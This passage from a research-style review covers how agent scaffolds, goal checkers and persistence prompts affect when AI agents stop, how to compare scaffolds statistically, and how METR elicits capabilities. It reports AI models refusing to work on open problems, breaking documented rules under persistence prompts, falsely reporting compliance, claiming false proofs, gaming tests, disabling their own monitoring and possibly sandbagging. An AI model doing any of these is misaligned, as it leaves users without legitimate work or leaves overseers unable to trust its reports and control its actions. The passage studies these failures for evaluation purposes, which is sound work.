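In Claude Code and Codex, a message without a tool call ends the loop, so a model that writes "next I will check the log" but omits the call ends its run, just as a model that gives up does. Other scaffolds end the run only when the model calls a submit tool. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a scaffold in *UniACE* and moved seven agent benchmarks into it. Their scaffold treats plain text as an incomplete step and gives the model another turn.

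A submit tool doesn't stop a model from giving up, because the model can submit a statement that it failed. In one UniACE run, the agent had to name the spouse of the mayor of a fighter's hometown. A search result led it to the fighter's birthplace instead of the town the benchmark's designers intended. It couldn't find the spouse of the birthplace's mayor, and at step 11 of 20 it submitted "I could not find information".

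Continue prompts are a compromise between the two rules. Plain text doesn't end the run immediately, but can end it later if the scaffold limits the number of prompts, as Khanal and colleagues' scaffold did.

The instructions can also give the model a ready-made way to stop, such as a template instruction to answer "I do not know" if it doesn't know. This encourages honest reports, but it also makes stopping as easy as answering. A similar hint misled GPT-4 in *WebArena*.

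Scaffolds also differ in what they show the model about failed steps. Some add each result to a growing list of messages and leave the model to work out what went wrong. UniACE's scaffold stores errors separately from results. After a failed step, it prompts the model not to repeat the error and, after several failures, to "try a completely different approach".

Compaction can end a run more directly than by removing an instruction. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes runs in which compaction removed earlier tool calls containing web addresses. When a Claude model then tried to open a page, Anthropic's service returned an error code meaning the address was not in the earlier conversation. The surrounding software didn't handle this error properly, and 314 runs ended that way. In a table of scores, these runs would look like failures by the model.

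A scaffold may also show the model its budget. Codex can do this when it works towards a goal set by the user. Each continue prompt then includes the time elapsed, the tokens used, the total budget and the tokens left, according to Vaughan's blog post *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026). This should help the model finish cleanly instead of starting work it can't complete. But it could also encourage the model to stop early, since Greenblatt's agents used a budget as an excuse when they had one. Vaughan gives no measurements of either effect.

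### Goal checkers and restart loops

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each added a "/goal" command to their coding agents. The user states a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing, and the agent keeps starting new turns until the condition is met. Willison describes the Codex version as a "Ralph loop", programmers' slang for a loop that keeps sending an agent back to the same job.

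The two products differ in who decides that the job is done. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that the Codex agent itself examines the evidence after each turn and decides whether it has met the goal. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal* (2026), the agent has to record that decision with a tool call, and a goal can end as achieved, as unmet because something external blocked it, or because the budget ran out. The log is therefore more informative than one that uses a single code for every message that ends a turn, but "achieved" and "unmet" are still the model's own claims.

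Claude Code, which Anthropic says got the command in the week of 11 May, uses a separate small, fast model as a checker. After each turn, the checker reads the conversation and judges whether the condition holds. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* lists three things that end the loop: the checker finds the condition met, the checker judges it impossible, or an error occurs that the user has to fix. VentureBeat reports that the checker only decides whether the work is done, which leaves out the verdict of impossibility. That verdict matters most here because the checker may agree with an agent's convincing but false claim of impossibility and end the run.

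Anthropic explains that the checker doesn't run commands or read files, so it can only go by what Claude has shown in the conversation. If Claude writes that all tests pass but hasn't run them, the checker has to notice that the test output is missing. A good condition therefore states how Claude should prove the result. One of Anthropic's examples, which VentureBeat quotes, is that a particular test command must finish without an error.

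Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the model doing the work is "the worst judge of whether it's done". He may be right, but a separate checker isn't necessarily a good judge. Kaddour and colleagues found that separate agents judging finished code were far too confident. Those agents used the same models as the agents that wrote the code, so a different model might do better. A checker that sees real test output should also do better than one that relies on a summary. Neither Anthropic's guide nor the VentureBeat article gives figures for how often runs stop early with and without the checker.

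### One question in two frameworks

A question from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a set of tool-use tests, shows how much an attempt's ending can depend on the scaffold. Task 61 of its web-search section asks who, as of April 2025, was headmistress of the high school attended by the head coach of the women's football team with the most Olympic titles. The agent has to identify the United States team, its coach Emma Hayes, her old school (Parliament Hill School in London), and the headmistress, Sarah Creasey.

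Zhu and colleagues gave the question to Gemini 2.5 Flash in BFCL's own framework and in UniACE, with the same search tools, live web access and a limit of 20 steps. Each framework had one run with text excerpts in the search results and one without. The matched runs began with the same three searches, and the third found Hayes but not her school. The model then answered "I do not know" in both BFCL runs, but in UniACE it kept searching and found the right answer, after five steps with excerpts and eight without.

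BFCL's instructions had offered the model the exact words "I do not know", and its loop accepts any plain text as the final answer. UniACE has no such template. If the model had written that as plain text in UniACE, the scaffold would have treated it as no answer and given the model another turn.

BFCL's instructions for this task were three sentences about the format of the answer. UniACE's were about 120 lines long and included a worked example with several searches in a row. UniACE also used a separate prompt between turns to have the model list the information it had, what was missing and how many steps remained. It handled memory and errors differently too, as described above. Because the instructions, memory, template and ending rule all changed together, the comparison can't show which of them made the difference, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

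The shorter run's five steps are just enough for the three shared searches, one more search and the submission. The model therefore probably never wrote a plain "I do not know" for the ending rule to reject. This makes the instructions or the missing template a more likely cause than the submit tool, at least for that run.

Chance could also explain the result. If two of the four runs were going to succeed regardless of the framework, both would be UniACE runs one time in six. The researchers also chose this task to illustrate a difference, so it isn't a typical case.

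On the whole web-search section, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.0% in UniACE with live web access, compared with 59.0% in BFCL's published results. Qwen3-30B-A3B improved only from 22.5% to 24.5%. On other benchmarks, the common scaffold raised some scores and lowered others. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on database tasks, apparently because it no longer had to write its commands in a text format that the software often couldn't read. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on retail customer service tasks. On an earlier version of those tasks, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 41 points in the original framework but trailed it by 27 in UniACE.

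These scores don't show how often a model gave up. Zhu and colleagues sorted failures into six categories, such as unreadable output, reasoning errors and timeouts, but had no category for a model that stops trying.

### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace's comparison is better controlled. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that may require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. None of the models used its extended reasoning mode.

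The first scaffold, ReAct, is the standard loop in which one agent alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner writes a plan, an actor carries it out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason. The third, planner-then-executor, writes one plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh prompt.

The table shows the percentage of successful runs on the harder questions, with 95% confidence intervals. It leaves out the runs that ended in the web-address error.

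| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 (24.0–39.1) | 50.7 (41.7–59.6) | 24.5 (17.6–31.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 (42.6–61.6) | 74.4 (65.1–82.7) | 71.0 (62.1–79.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 (47.7–63.6) | 83.7 (75.9–90.7) | 82.4 (73.8–90.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 (60.5–77.9) | 75.2 (67.1–82.9) | 86.0 (79.1–92.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 (68.2–84.1) | 77.9 (70.2–84.9) | 82.2 (74.4–89.1) |

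The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus 4.7 between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater. This figure excludes runs that a software error ended, which affected only Claude models in the second and third scaffolds. If those runs all count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points, with an interval of about 7 to 22. If the excluded Planner-Actor-Rater runs had all succeeded, the gap would be about 31 points. The difference is clear either way, but half of the 28 points depends on how we treat the excluded runs.

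A scaffold and a model interact if the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. The table suggests that they do, because planner-then-executor was the worst scaffold for Haiku and the best for Gemini. Starace tested this with a regression that predicts success from the model, the scaffold and the level of difficulty. Letting the effect of each scaffold vary by model improved the fit far more than would be expected by chance (χ² = 122 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001).

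Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But it was not true on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model's score in one scaffold can therefore be well below its score in another.

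ReAct's low scores may not come from its loop, though, because it had an interactive browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Planner-then-executor and Planner-Actor-Rater shared one set of tools, so comparing them is a fairer test of structure. It is also the closest the study comes to testing a checker that must agree before the run ends. On the harder questions, Planner-Actor-Rater beat planner-then-executor by 26 points for Haiku, the weakest model. The two were about equal for Sonnet and Opus, and Planner-Actor-Rater was 11 points worse for Gemini. Planner-Actor-Rater can also revise its plan, so the rater isn't the only difference, but the results don't suggest that adding a checker helps every model.

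ReAct did worst for most of the models, even though agents made the most tool calls in it. On the harder questions, they averaged 22.0 calls in ReAct, 8.8 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 in planner-then-executor. A short run is therefore poor evidence that an agent gave up. The study doesn't count early stops, and it classes runs that timed out without an answer as wrong.

### Five scaffolds with GPT-4o

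An older comparison shows how easily chance can look like an effect of the scaffold. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source coding agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 tasks. Together the agents solved 184, but all five solved only 52 of these. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model was able to solve the 37 tasks that the best agent missed and another solved, and that the scaffold had prevented it from doing so.

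The first part of that conclusion is right if the solutions were genuine. The second part doesn't follow, because repeated runs of a single scaffold also solve different tasks. Hao and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the five DeepSWE-preview runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured allow a rough comparison. The other four GPT-4o agents each missed 65 to 82 of the 184 tasks, so the average agent solved between 38% and 40% of the 300.

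| | Five scaffolds, GPT-4o | One scaffold, five runs, DeepSWE-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in an average run | 38–40% | 34.4% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 61.3% | 52.9% |
| Tasks solved all five times | 17.3% | 15.5% |

In both columns, five runs together solved about one and a half times as many tasks as an average run, and the number of tasks solved in every run was a little under half that average. The models and tasks differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, the five scaffolds overlap about as much as we might see if they were equally good and their results differed only by chance.

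The totals are better evidence of a real difference. The best agent was at least nine percentage points ahead of the next, while the best and worst of ten repeated runs in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues were never more than six points apart. But the scaffold's design may not be the only reason for the lead. The best agent's 49% is high for GPT-4o. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists three scaffolds that solved 23%, 38% and 39% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the same model. The task sets differ, and according to the survey, retry budgets and other settings don't always match across such results. An agent that makes several attempts and picks the best would have an advantage.

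### How much depends on the scaffold

Leaderboards contain many more combinations of models and scaffolds than any one experiment. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used them to estimate how much of the variation in agents' ability comes from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 143 submissions and 62,682 attempts, the model accounted for 88% of the variation, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the shares were 53%, 38% and 9%, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the effects of models and scaffolds. Among the 35 submissions where models and scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%.

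Even with a share of only 8%, the scaffold can noticeably change an agent's success rate. The model's share is large partly because the leaderboard includes both weak and strong models. Bulut estimates the scaffold variance on Terminal-Bench at 0.22 on the log-odds scale, a standard deviation of about 0.47. On a task where an agent has an even chance, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the success rate from 50% to about 62%, while a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%. The model should therefore come first when choosing an agent, but a 12-point difference is too large to ignore when interpreting a failed run.

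On Terminal-Bench, models rank in mostly the same order across scaffolds. Across 25 models, Bulut found a correlation of 0.95 between ability estimated from other scaffolds and ability measured in one reference scaffold. Reversals like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in UniACE are probably uncommon on this benchmark.

These estimates aren't causal, because the teams that submit agents choose which models to put in which scaffolds. Submissions with the same model and scaffold names also differed by more than measurement error can explain, perhaps because of new scaffold versions or different numbers of attempts. Faulty result files can distort the estimates even more. Two submissions to SWE-bench Verified had files that contradicted their reported scores, and including them would have raised the variance for particular pairs more than fivefold.

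### Designing a comparison

A fair comparison of two scaffolds uses the same model, tasks and tools. It also gives each run the same total number of tokens, including those used by planners, raters and checkers. Otherwise, a scaffold with a checker may do better only because it used more compute. The evaluator should record each scaffold's exact version and settings, because the name alone doesn't identify it.

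Finding out which part of a scaffold matters takes more work. Four features differed on task 61, and setting each one BFCL's way or UniACE's way gives 16 combinations. Testing BFCL's framework and then changing one feature at a time takes only five versions, but would miss effects that appear only when two features change together. For instance, removing the template might matter little if the loop still accepts any plain text as an answer.

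Each version then needs several runs. Suppose scaffold A succeeds in 12 of 20 runs and scaffold B in 8 of 20, each on 20 different tasks. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of the square root of [(0.6 × 0.4)/20 + (0.4 × 0.6)/20], or about 15 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly −10 to +50 points, so scaffold B could still be better. An evaluator would need nearly 100 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points.

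An evaluator who wants to generalise learns less from repeated runs of one task than from runs on separate tasks, because the repeated runs share that task's difficulty. Starace's intervals account for this. Grouping the three attempts at each question gives a margin of about 8 points on either side for the 258 ReAct runs of Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, whereas treating the runs as independent would give about 6.

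Running both scaffolds on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because the evaluator can compare results task by task. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) ran two agents with the same base model and similar tools on 500 tasks. One solved 265 and the other 245. Both solved 205 of the same tasks, so the first alone solved 60 and the second alone solved 40. Ignoring the pairing, the gap of four percentage points has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Counting only the 100 tasks on which the results differed lowers the standard error to about 2 points, which makes the gap borderline statistically significant.

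Coding how each run ended can reveal a difference that is not visible in the scores. Suppose two of scaffold A's eight failures are early stops, compared with eight of scaffold B's 12. The early-stop rates are then 10% and 40% of all runs, a gap of 30 points with a standard error of about 13. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the gap in success rates, but it is not conclusive, because an exact test gives about a 6.5% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction if the two scaffolds were equally prone to early stops. The coding also helps the evaluator decide what to try next, since changing the ending rule or adding a continue prompt might recover some of B's failures but would not fix wrong answers.

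Very few studies have compared how often models stop early in different scaffolds. The work by Zhu and colleagues, Starace, Hao and colleagues and Bulut compares success across many scaffolds but doesn't report the rate of early stops in each. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues came closest by comparing two tuned scaffolds, but they recorded only seven false claims of impossibility in total, so chance could account for the difference between the scaffolds. Their count also leaves out runs that stopped without calling the task impossible.

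## Telling a model not to give up

An evaluator can also leave the scaffold unchanged and tell the model to keep working. The clearest published case is the prompt that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra used to prove the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. That prompt contains much more than an instruction to persist, although Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* says that "all it took was telling the artificial intelligence not to give up".

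### The conjecture and its proof

A graph here is a set of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would cut one part of the graph off from another. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles such that each edge lies on exactly two of them. A cube is an easy case because the outlines of its six faces are cycles, and each edge borders exactly two faces. A graph with a bridge has no such list, because a bridge lies on no cycle.

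Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, cites a letter suggesting that the problem is at least 80 years old, although press reports said 50. The argument in OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* takes about two pages. It gives every edge two labels out of a set of eight, so that at each point, each label appears on either none or exactly two of the edges that meet there. The edges that share a label then form separate cycles, and each edge lies on two cycles because it has two labels. The proof turns the labelling requirement into a system of linear equations and shows that the system always has a solution. Carmesin, in *The cycle double cover theorem*, confirms that the proof is correct and reports several independent versions in Lean.

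The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, thinks someone could have found this proof in the 1980s. He imagines a person trying the natural labelling, seeing it fail and moving on, whereas the model kept trying small variations. If that is right, solving the problem took patience more than new theory, and encouragement should help most on problems like this. But Bloom expects such problems to be a small share of open problems, and nobody knows in advance which they are.

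### What the prompt contained

Several instructions in OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* remove reasons for stopping. OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete proof exists, not to search the web to find out whether the conjecture was open, and not to answer that it was. Proofs for special kinds of graph did not count, nor did reductions to other unproved statements. If every current approach failed, the model had to start new rounds of work. It also had to work for at least eight hours before considering stopping.

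Much of the rest concerns how to search. The model could use up to 64 agents at once. It had to start them on different approaches, hide the current favourite approach from most of them, and redirect some when too many converged on one idea. An approach that got stuck on a step as hard as the conjecture itself counted as blocked until a new mechanism was proposed. Other agents looked for flaws in each candidate proof, using a list of likely errors such as loops that use an edge twice.

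The instructions about failure contradict each other. One passage allows the model, if no complete proof survives, to report the strongest result it has rigorously proved and the exact remaining gap. A later passage allows it to return only with a complete proof, so a model that obeyed this passage would have no honest way to end an unsuccessful run.

The proof took just under an hour, according to The Decoder, so the model did not work for the eight-hour minimum. The instruction may still have kept it from stopping even earlier. Although the run was short, 64 agents working in parallel can do up to 64 hours of work in one hour.

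### Models that decline open problems

Scientific American reports that many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid looking for a new proof by pointing to failed human attempts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because people spend less time on problems they believe are hard. Models may learn of such reputations from what people have written.

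Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, describes asking AI models whether the internal weights of AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak prediction rules into a strong one, always settle into a repeating cycle. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused to engage because it recognised the problem as open, and Wang had the same difficulty with every model in the project. Telling the models in follow-up messages that they "must keep pushing" led to no real progress.

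Wang made progress by dividing the work differently. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs, while Claude, in a fresh conversation each time, summarised the attempts and suggested directions. Claude's fifth summary reduced the problem to two paths, one towards a proof and one towards a counterexample. Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue the counterexample, and it produced the construction that settled the question. The work took about two weeks and more than a hundred queries. The refusals were poor evidence that the problem was out of reach, but encouragement alone did not overcome them. OpenAI's instruction to assume that an affirmative proof existed would have done harm here, because the answer was no.

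### Why one success cannot isolate the effect

OpenAI published no run without the encouragement. The same model, with the same 64 agents and a plain statement of the problem, might have found the proof too. The prompt also changed many other things, including the number of agents, the variety of approaches, the checks on candidate proofs and the rule for stopping, and any of these could have made the difference.

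It is also unclear how often similar attempts fail. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), the same model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Eight turned out to have been settled before the test began, and 75 of the other 92 were still open after the model had worked on them. It solved at most 17, although its own estimates implied it would solve at least 46. These were different problems, but the result shows that one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

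A proper test would keep the model, the agents, the checks and the maximum budget fixed, and vary two groups of instructions separately. The first group, about belief, tells the model to assume that a proof exists and not to answer that the problem is open. The second, about stopping, tells it to return no partial results and to work for a minimum time. Using neither group, either one, or both gives four prompts. The problems should be results proved too recently for the model to have seen, mixed with equally plausible false statements for the same reason that feasibility tests need impossible tasks. The evaluator would count correct proofs, false proofs, honest reports of failure and tokens used. About 140 runs per prompt, each on a separate problem, would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 20% to 35%.

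### Experiments on persistence instructions

OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 recommended telling the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* that the company credited a set of reminders, including this one, with raising its internal SWE-bench Verified score by close to 20%. That figure covers the whole set, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the persistence reminder.

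Lee and colleagues gave three open-weight models ten hard optimisation problems, with and without a "persistence harness". The harness added one line to the task telling the agent to see it through, and prompted it to continue, up to six times, if it tried to stop before meeting the goal. With the harness, the share of runs with a valid solution rose from 60.0% to 78.9%. Tool calls per run rose from 12.8 to 32.5, so each valid solution took about 41 calls instead of 21.

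Most of the improvement came from the continue prompts. On a normalised scale, average solution quality was 0.628 without the harness, 0.650 with the added line before any continue prompt, and 0.780 after six continue prompts. The gain had levelled off by the fourth. These results don't show whether the wording mattered or any message that gave the agent another turn would have worked as well. The underlying scaffold also included an instruction to keep working in both conditions, so even the baseline had some encouragement.

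*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also changed the instructions between attempts, but it changed much else at the same time. The study took 200 mathematical conjectures at random from recent papers and made further attempts at those left unresolved. The first prompt accepted "unresolved" as an answer, while the later ones told the model not to stop just because a problem was labelled open.

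| Attempt | Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed proofs or counterexamples | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 (41%) | $0.97 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 (22%) | $0.41 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 (18%) | $1.71 |

The later attempts found 43 candidate solutions that the first had missed, but encouragement may not be the reason. They also used stronger models that could read the earlier attempts, and they had no web search. Jenne and colleagues removed web search because some first attempts seemed to focus on reviewing the literature instead of the problem. The declining success rate isn't evidence against encouragement either, because the conjectures left after each round were the harder ones.

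Even the insistent prompts left 75 conjectures unresolved. Many of these final answers read as if a solution were close, but longer answers with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next attempt. Apparent progress is therefore a poor reason to keep running more attempts. Of the 125 proposed solutions, 70 were counterexamples, so a blanket instruction to assume that the conjecture is true would often have misdirected the model. Some of those counterexamples only exploited a careless statement of the conjecture. Only other instances of the same models checked the solutions.

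### Broken rules and wasted work

Researchers have tested persistence more thoroughly on tasks where the agent should stop. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues gave four models three tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a documented rule. One task was to bring a store of records under its size limit, which the agent could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. The persistence harness raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model, went from no violations in 48 runs to 13, but 11 of these were on the records task. Because the experiment used only three tasks, the exact rates may not carry over to other work.

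The same team's *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is much broader. It tested 12 open models on 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent can fully meet the goal only by breaking a rule. In one version of each scenario, the rule is in an internal document that the agent can read. In another, the user states the same rule in the instruction. The table shows the average share of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

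| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Persistence made violations more common in both versions, but where the rule appeared mattered more. A persistent agent that had the rule in its instructions broke it much less often than an ordinary agent that had to find it in a document. The agents had rarely overlooked the document, since in 98.3% of the violations by persistent agents in the document version, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool.

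*Unfinished-Bench* also includes the control that the optimisation experiment lacked. In a third condition, when an agent stopped, the scaffold sent it a message containing only a line that marked the message as automated. For nearly every model, violations stayed close to the rate without persistence. An extra turn was mostly harmless by itself, and the instruction to continue seems to have caused the added violations. In half of the cases where only the persistent agent broke the rule, it did so before receiving any continue prompt, so the instructions at the start were enough in those cases.

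In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It correctly stopped twice and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second continue prompt, it sent the money through an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user had stated the signature rule, the model refused through six continue prompts. A scaffold that treats every stop as giving up can lead a model to break a rule after it has correctly stopped and reported the problem.

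The median run also used 934,000 input tokens with persistence and 255,000 without, although no amount of work could fully meet the goal within the rules. A model judge examined 178 violations that occurred only with persistence and found that the agent had falsely reported compliance in 60. The sample included similar numbers of runs from most models, so this proportion isn't an overall rate, but it shows that a user can't rely on the agent's final report to find such violations.

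In October 2026, OpenAI named "benign" over-persistence as a possible explanation for misconduct by its agents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### False proofs and gamed tests

Telling a model to return only with a complete proof can lead it to call a flawed argument complete. This risk was visible in early 2026, when the organisers of First Proof, a set of ten research problems, tried several models on them. The models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, Scientific American reports. An instruction can also determine which side a model argues. In *BrokenMath* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B tried to prove false statements when told to, and when told to prove the opposite instead, it followed that instruction in 97.7% of cases.

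The best models have improved since then. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to try to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. On the August set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did. But the models were only asked to "try", with no minimum time and no ban on partial results. Nobody has published the rate of false proofs under a prompt like OpenAI's, so GPT-6.1 Sol may still claim false proofs under one.

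The same pressure can lead a coding agent to satisfy the tests without solving the task. Claude models did this in Ghosh's experiment, where no correct solution could pass the tests, but the experiment did not vary the instructions. Lee and colleagues count some similar behaviour as violations, such as raising a storage limit so that a check passes, but they do not report a separate rate for it. How much an instruction to persist increases test gaming is still unmeasured.

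### When to use such instructions

OpenAI has changed its advice. *Using GPT-5.6* describes the model as already "proactive and persistent" and tells developers to define which actions a request allows and which need approval. It also reports that, in a sample of internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. It is worth testing whether removing a "keep going" line written for an older model makes any difference.

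Encouragement is most useful where someone can easily check the result and the agent can do little damage while working. The cycle double cover problem met both conditions, since a false proof would have failed a Lean check and the task required no changes to anyone's records or systems. A bookkeeping job with access to a payment system meets neither condition. If the work involves real systems, limits on what the agent may do belong in the instruction itself, because agents follow rules there much more reliably than rules in a document.

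Questioning the agent also helps. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the three open-weight models broke the rules in 68.8% of persistent runs when left alone, but in 41.7% when a simulated user kept asking why they had acted as they did. A user who only expressed trust made almost no difference, at 65.3%.

The agent also needs an acceptable way to report failure, but if that option is too easy to use, the agent may stop early. Jenne and colleagues' first prompt asked for a sustained attempt but allowed the answer "unresolved" if the model stated its strongest results and the exact remaining gap. For the invoice program, the developer could ask the agent to try at least three different repairs before stopping, change nothing outside the project folder, and list what it tried if a test still fails. If the agent stops anyway, the developer can reasonably tell it to continue a few times,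 as long as each prompt repeats the limits and allows the agent to answer that it is blocked.

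## What one attempt lets an evaluator conclude

An evaluator who has read the transcripts, checked the task and repeated the run still has to decide what to report. Someone who asks whether a model "can do" a task may want to know whether it ever succeeds, how often, or what a user will get from one try.

| Question | Number that answers it | What one failed run adds |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model ever do this task? | One verified success or, for a set of tasks, pass@k | Very little |
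| How often does it do this task? | The share of repeated runs that succeed | It rules out only success rates above 95% |
| What will a user get from one try? | The average success rate on similar tasks, in the user's own set-up | One result out of the many needed for an average |

Results on similar tasks make a single failure more informative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. If it tries two tasks from each group once, it will fail both tasks from the group it always fails and, on average, one of the mixed tasks. So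 after a single failure, the chance that GPT-5 sometimes solves the task is about one in three.

### For and against scoring a single attempt

In its o1 system card, OpenAI used pass@1 as its main measure on SWE-bench Verified because a software engineer has to write a change without knowing which tests it must pass. Pass@10 would be too optimistic for a user in that position.

Single attempts also cost less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Knowing When to Stop: Bayesian Optimal Stopping for LLM Evaluations* (Pilditch, 2026) calculates that testing one model on 200 tasks of 1,000 questions each, with five repetitions, requires a million calls. In some agent benchmarks, a single task costs hundreds of dollars in tokens. Trying each task once lets an evaluator cover more tasks with the same number of runs.

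Single attempts can't show which failures would repeat, which matters to anyone who can check a result and try again. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that does as well on each task as the best agent METR had tested on it. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warns that the larger figure is based on the luckiest agent for each task and may include cheating. It doesn't think anyone could build an agent that came close to 10 hours with one attempt per task.

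Giving a model one attempt at each of many tasks is a good way to measure what a user will get, but a single failure is weak evidence that the model can't do that particular task.

### Why safety evaluations need an upper bound

A safety evaluator often has to decide whether a model is unable to do something, such as break into a company's network without help. This requires an upper bound on the model's ability that holds under any set-up an attacker might plausibly use. One success can refute the bound, but failures support it only weakly, because they are evidence of a low success rate only in the set-up tested. An attacker may write better prompts, build a better scaffold or, with a copy of the model, train it further.

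METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines address this problem by sorting failures according to how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures have a simple fix that works on nearly any task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

METR's list of spurious failures includes giving up with plenty of token budget left and assuming that a resource must be missing because the task seems too hard. The second covers many false claims that a task is impossible. Dropping one particular approach too easily is a tradeoff, since a model trained out of this habit might persist with bad approaches. To recognise a spurious failure, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and whether it recurs in the same direction. The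 failure in the invoice run meets the first criterion, because anyone who had read the instructions could have pointed to the "vendor" folder.

METR's guidelines tell evaluators to fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is reasonable for an upper bound on a dangerous ability because it assumes the worst. It would be wrong in an estimate of what users get, since a user whose agent quits has no result. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not tested whether its three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

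### METR's evaluations from o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. It reported that neither exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities because small changes to the scaffold had improved the results substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) classed 16 of 32 failed runs by o1 as premature abandonment, compared with eight of 31 by an older GPT-4 model, though o1's failures came from harder tasks. The category includes runs in which the model submitted an answer without checking it, so o1 did not openly give up in every one of the 16. Even so, runs that a model left unfinished or unchecked are weak evidence of what it could have done.

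By the time it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, METR was checking directly for underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI model reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal anything that could make the results misleading.

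The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes how METR recalculated the model's time horizon under different assumptions to see how much it might be underestimating the model.

| Assumption | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
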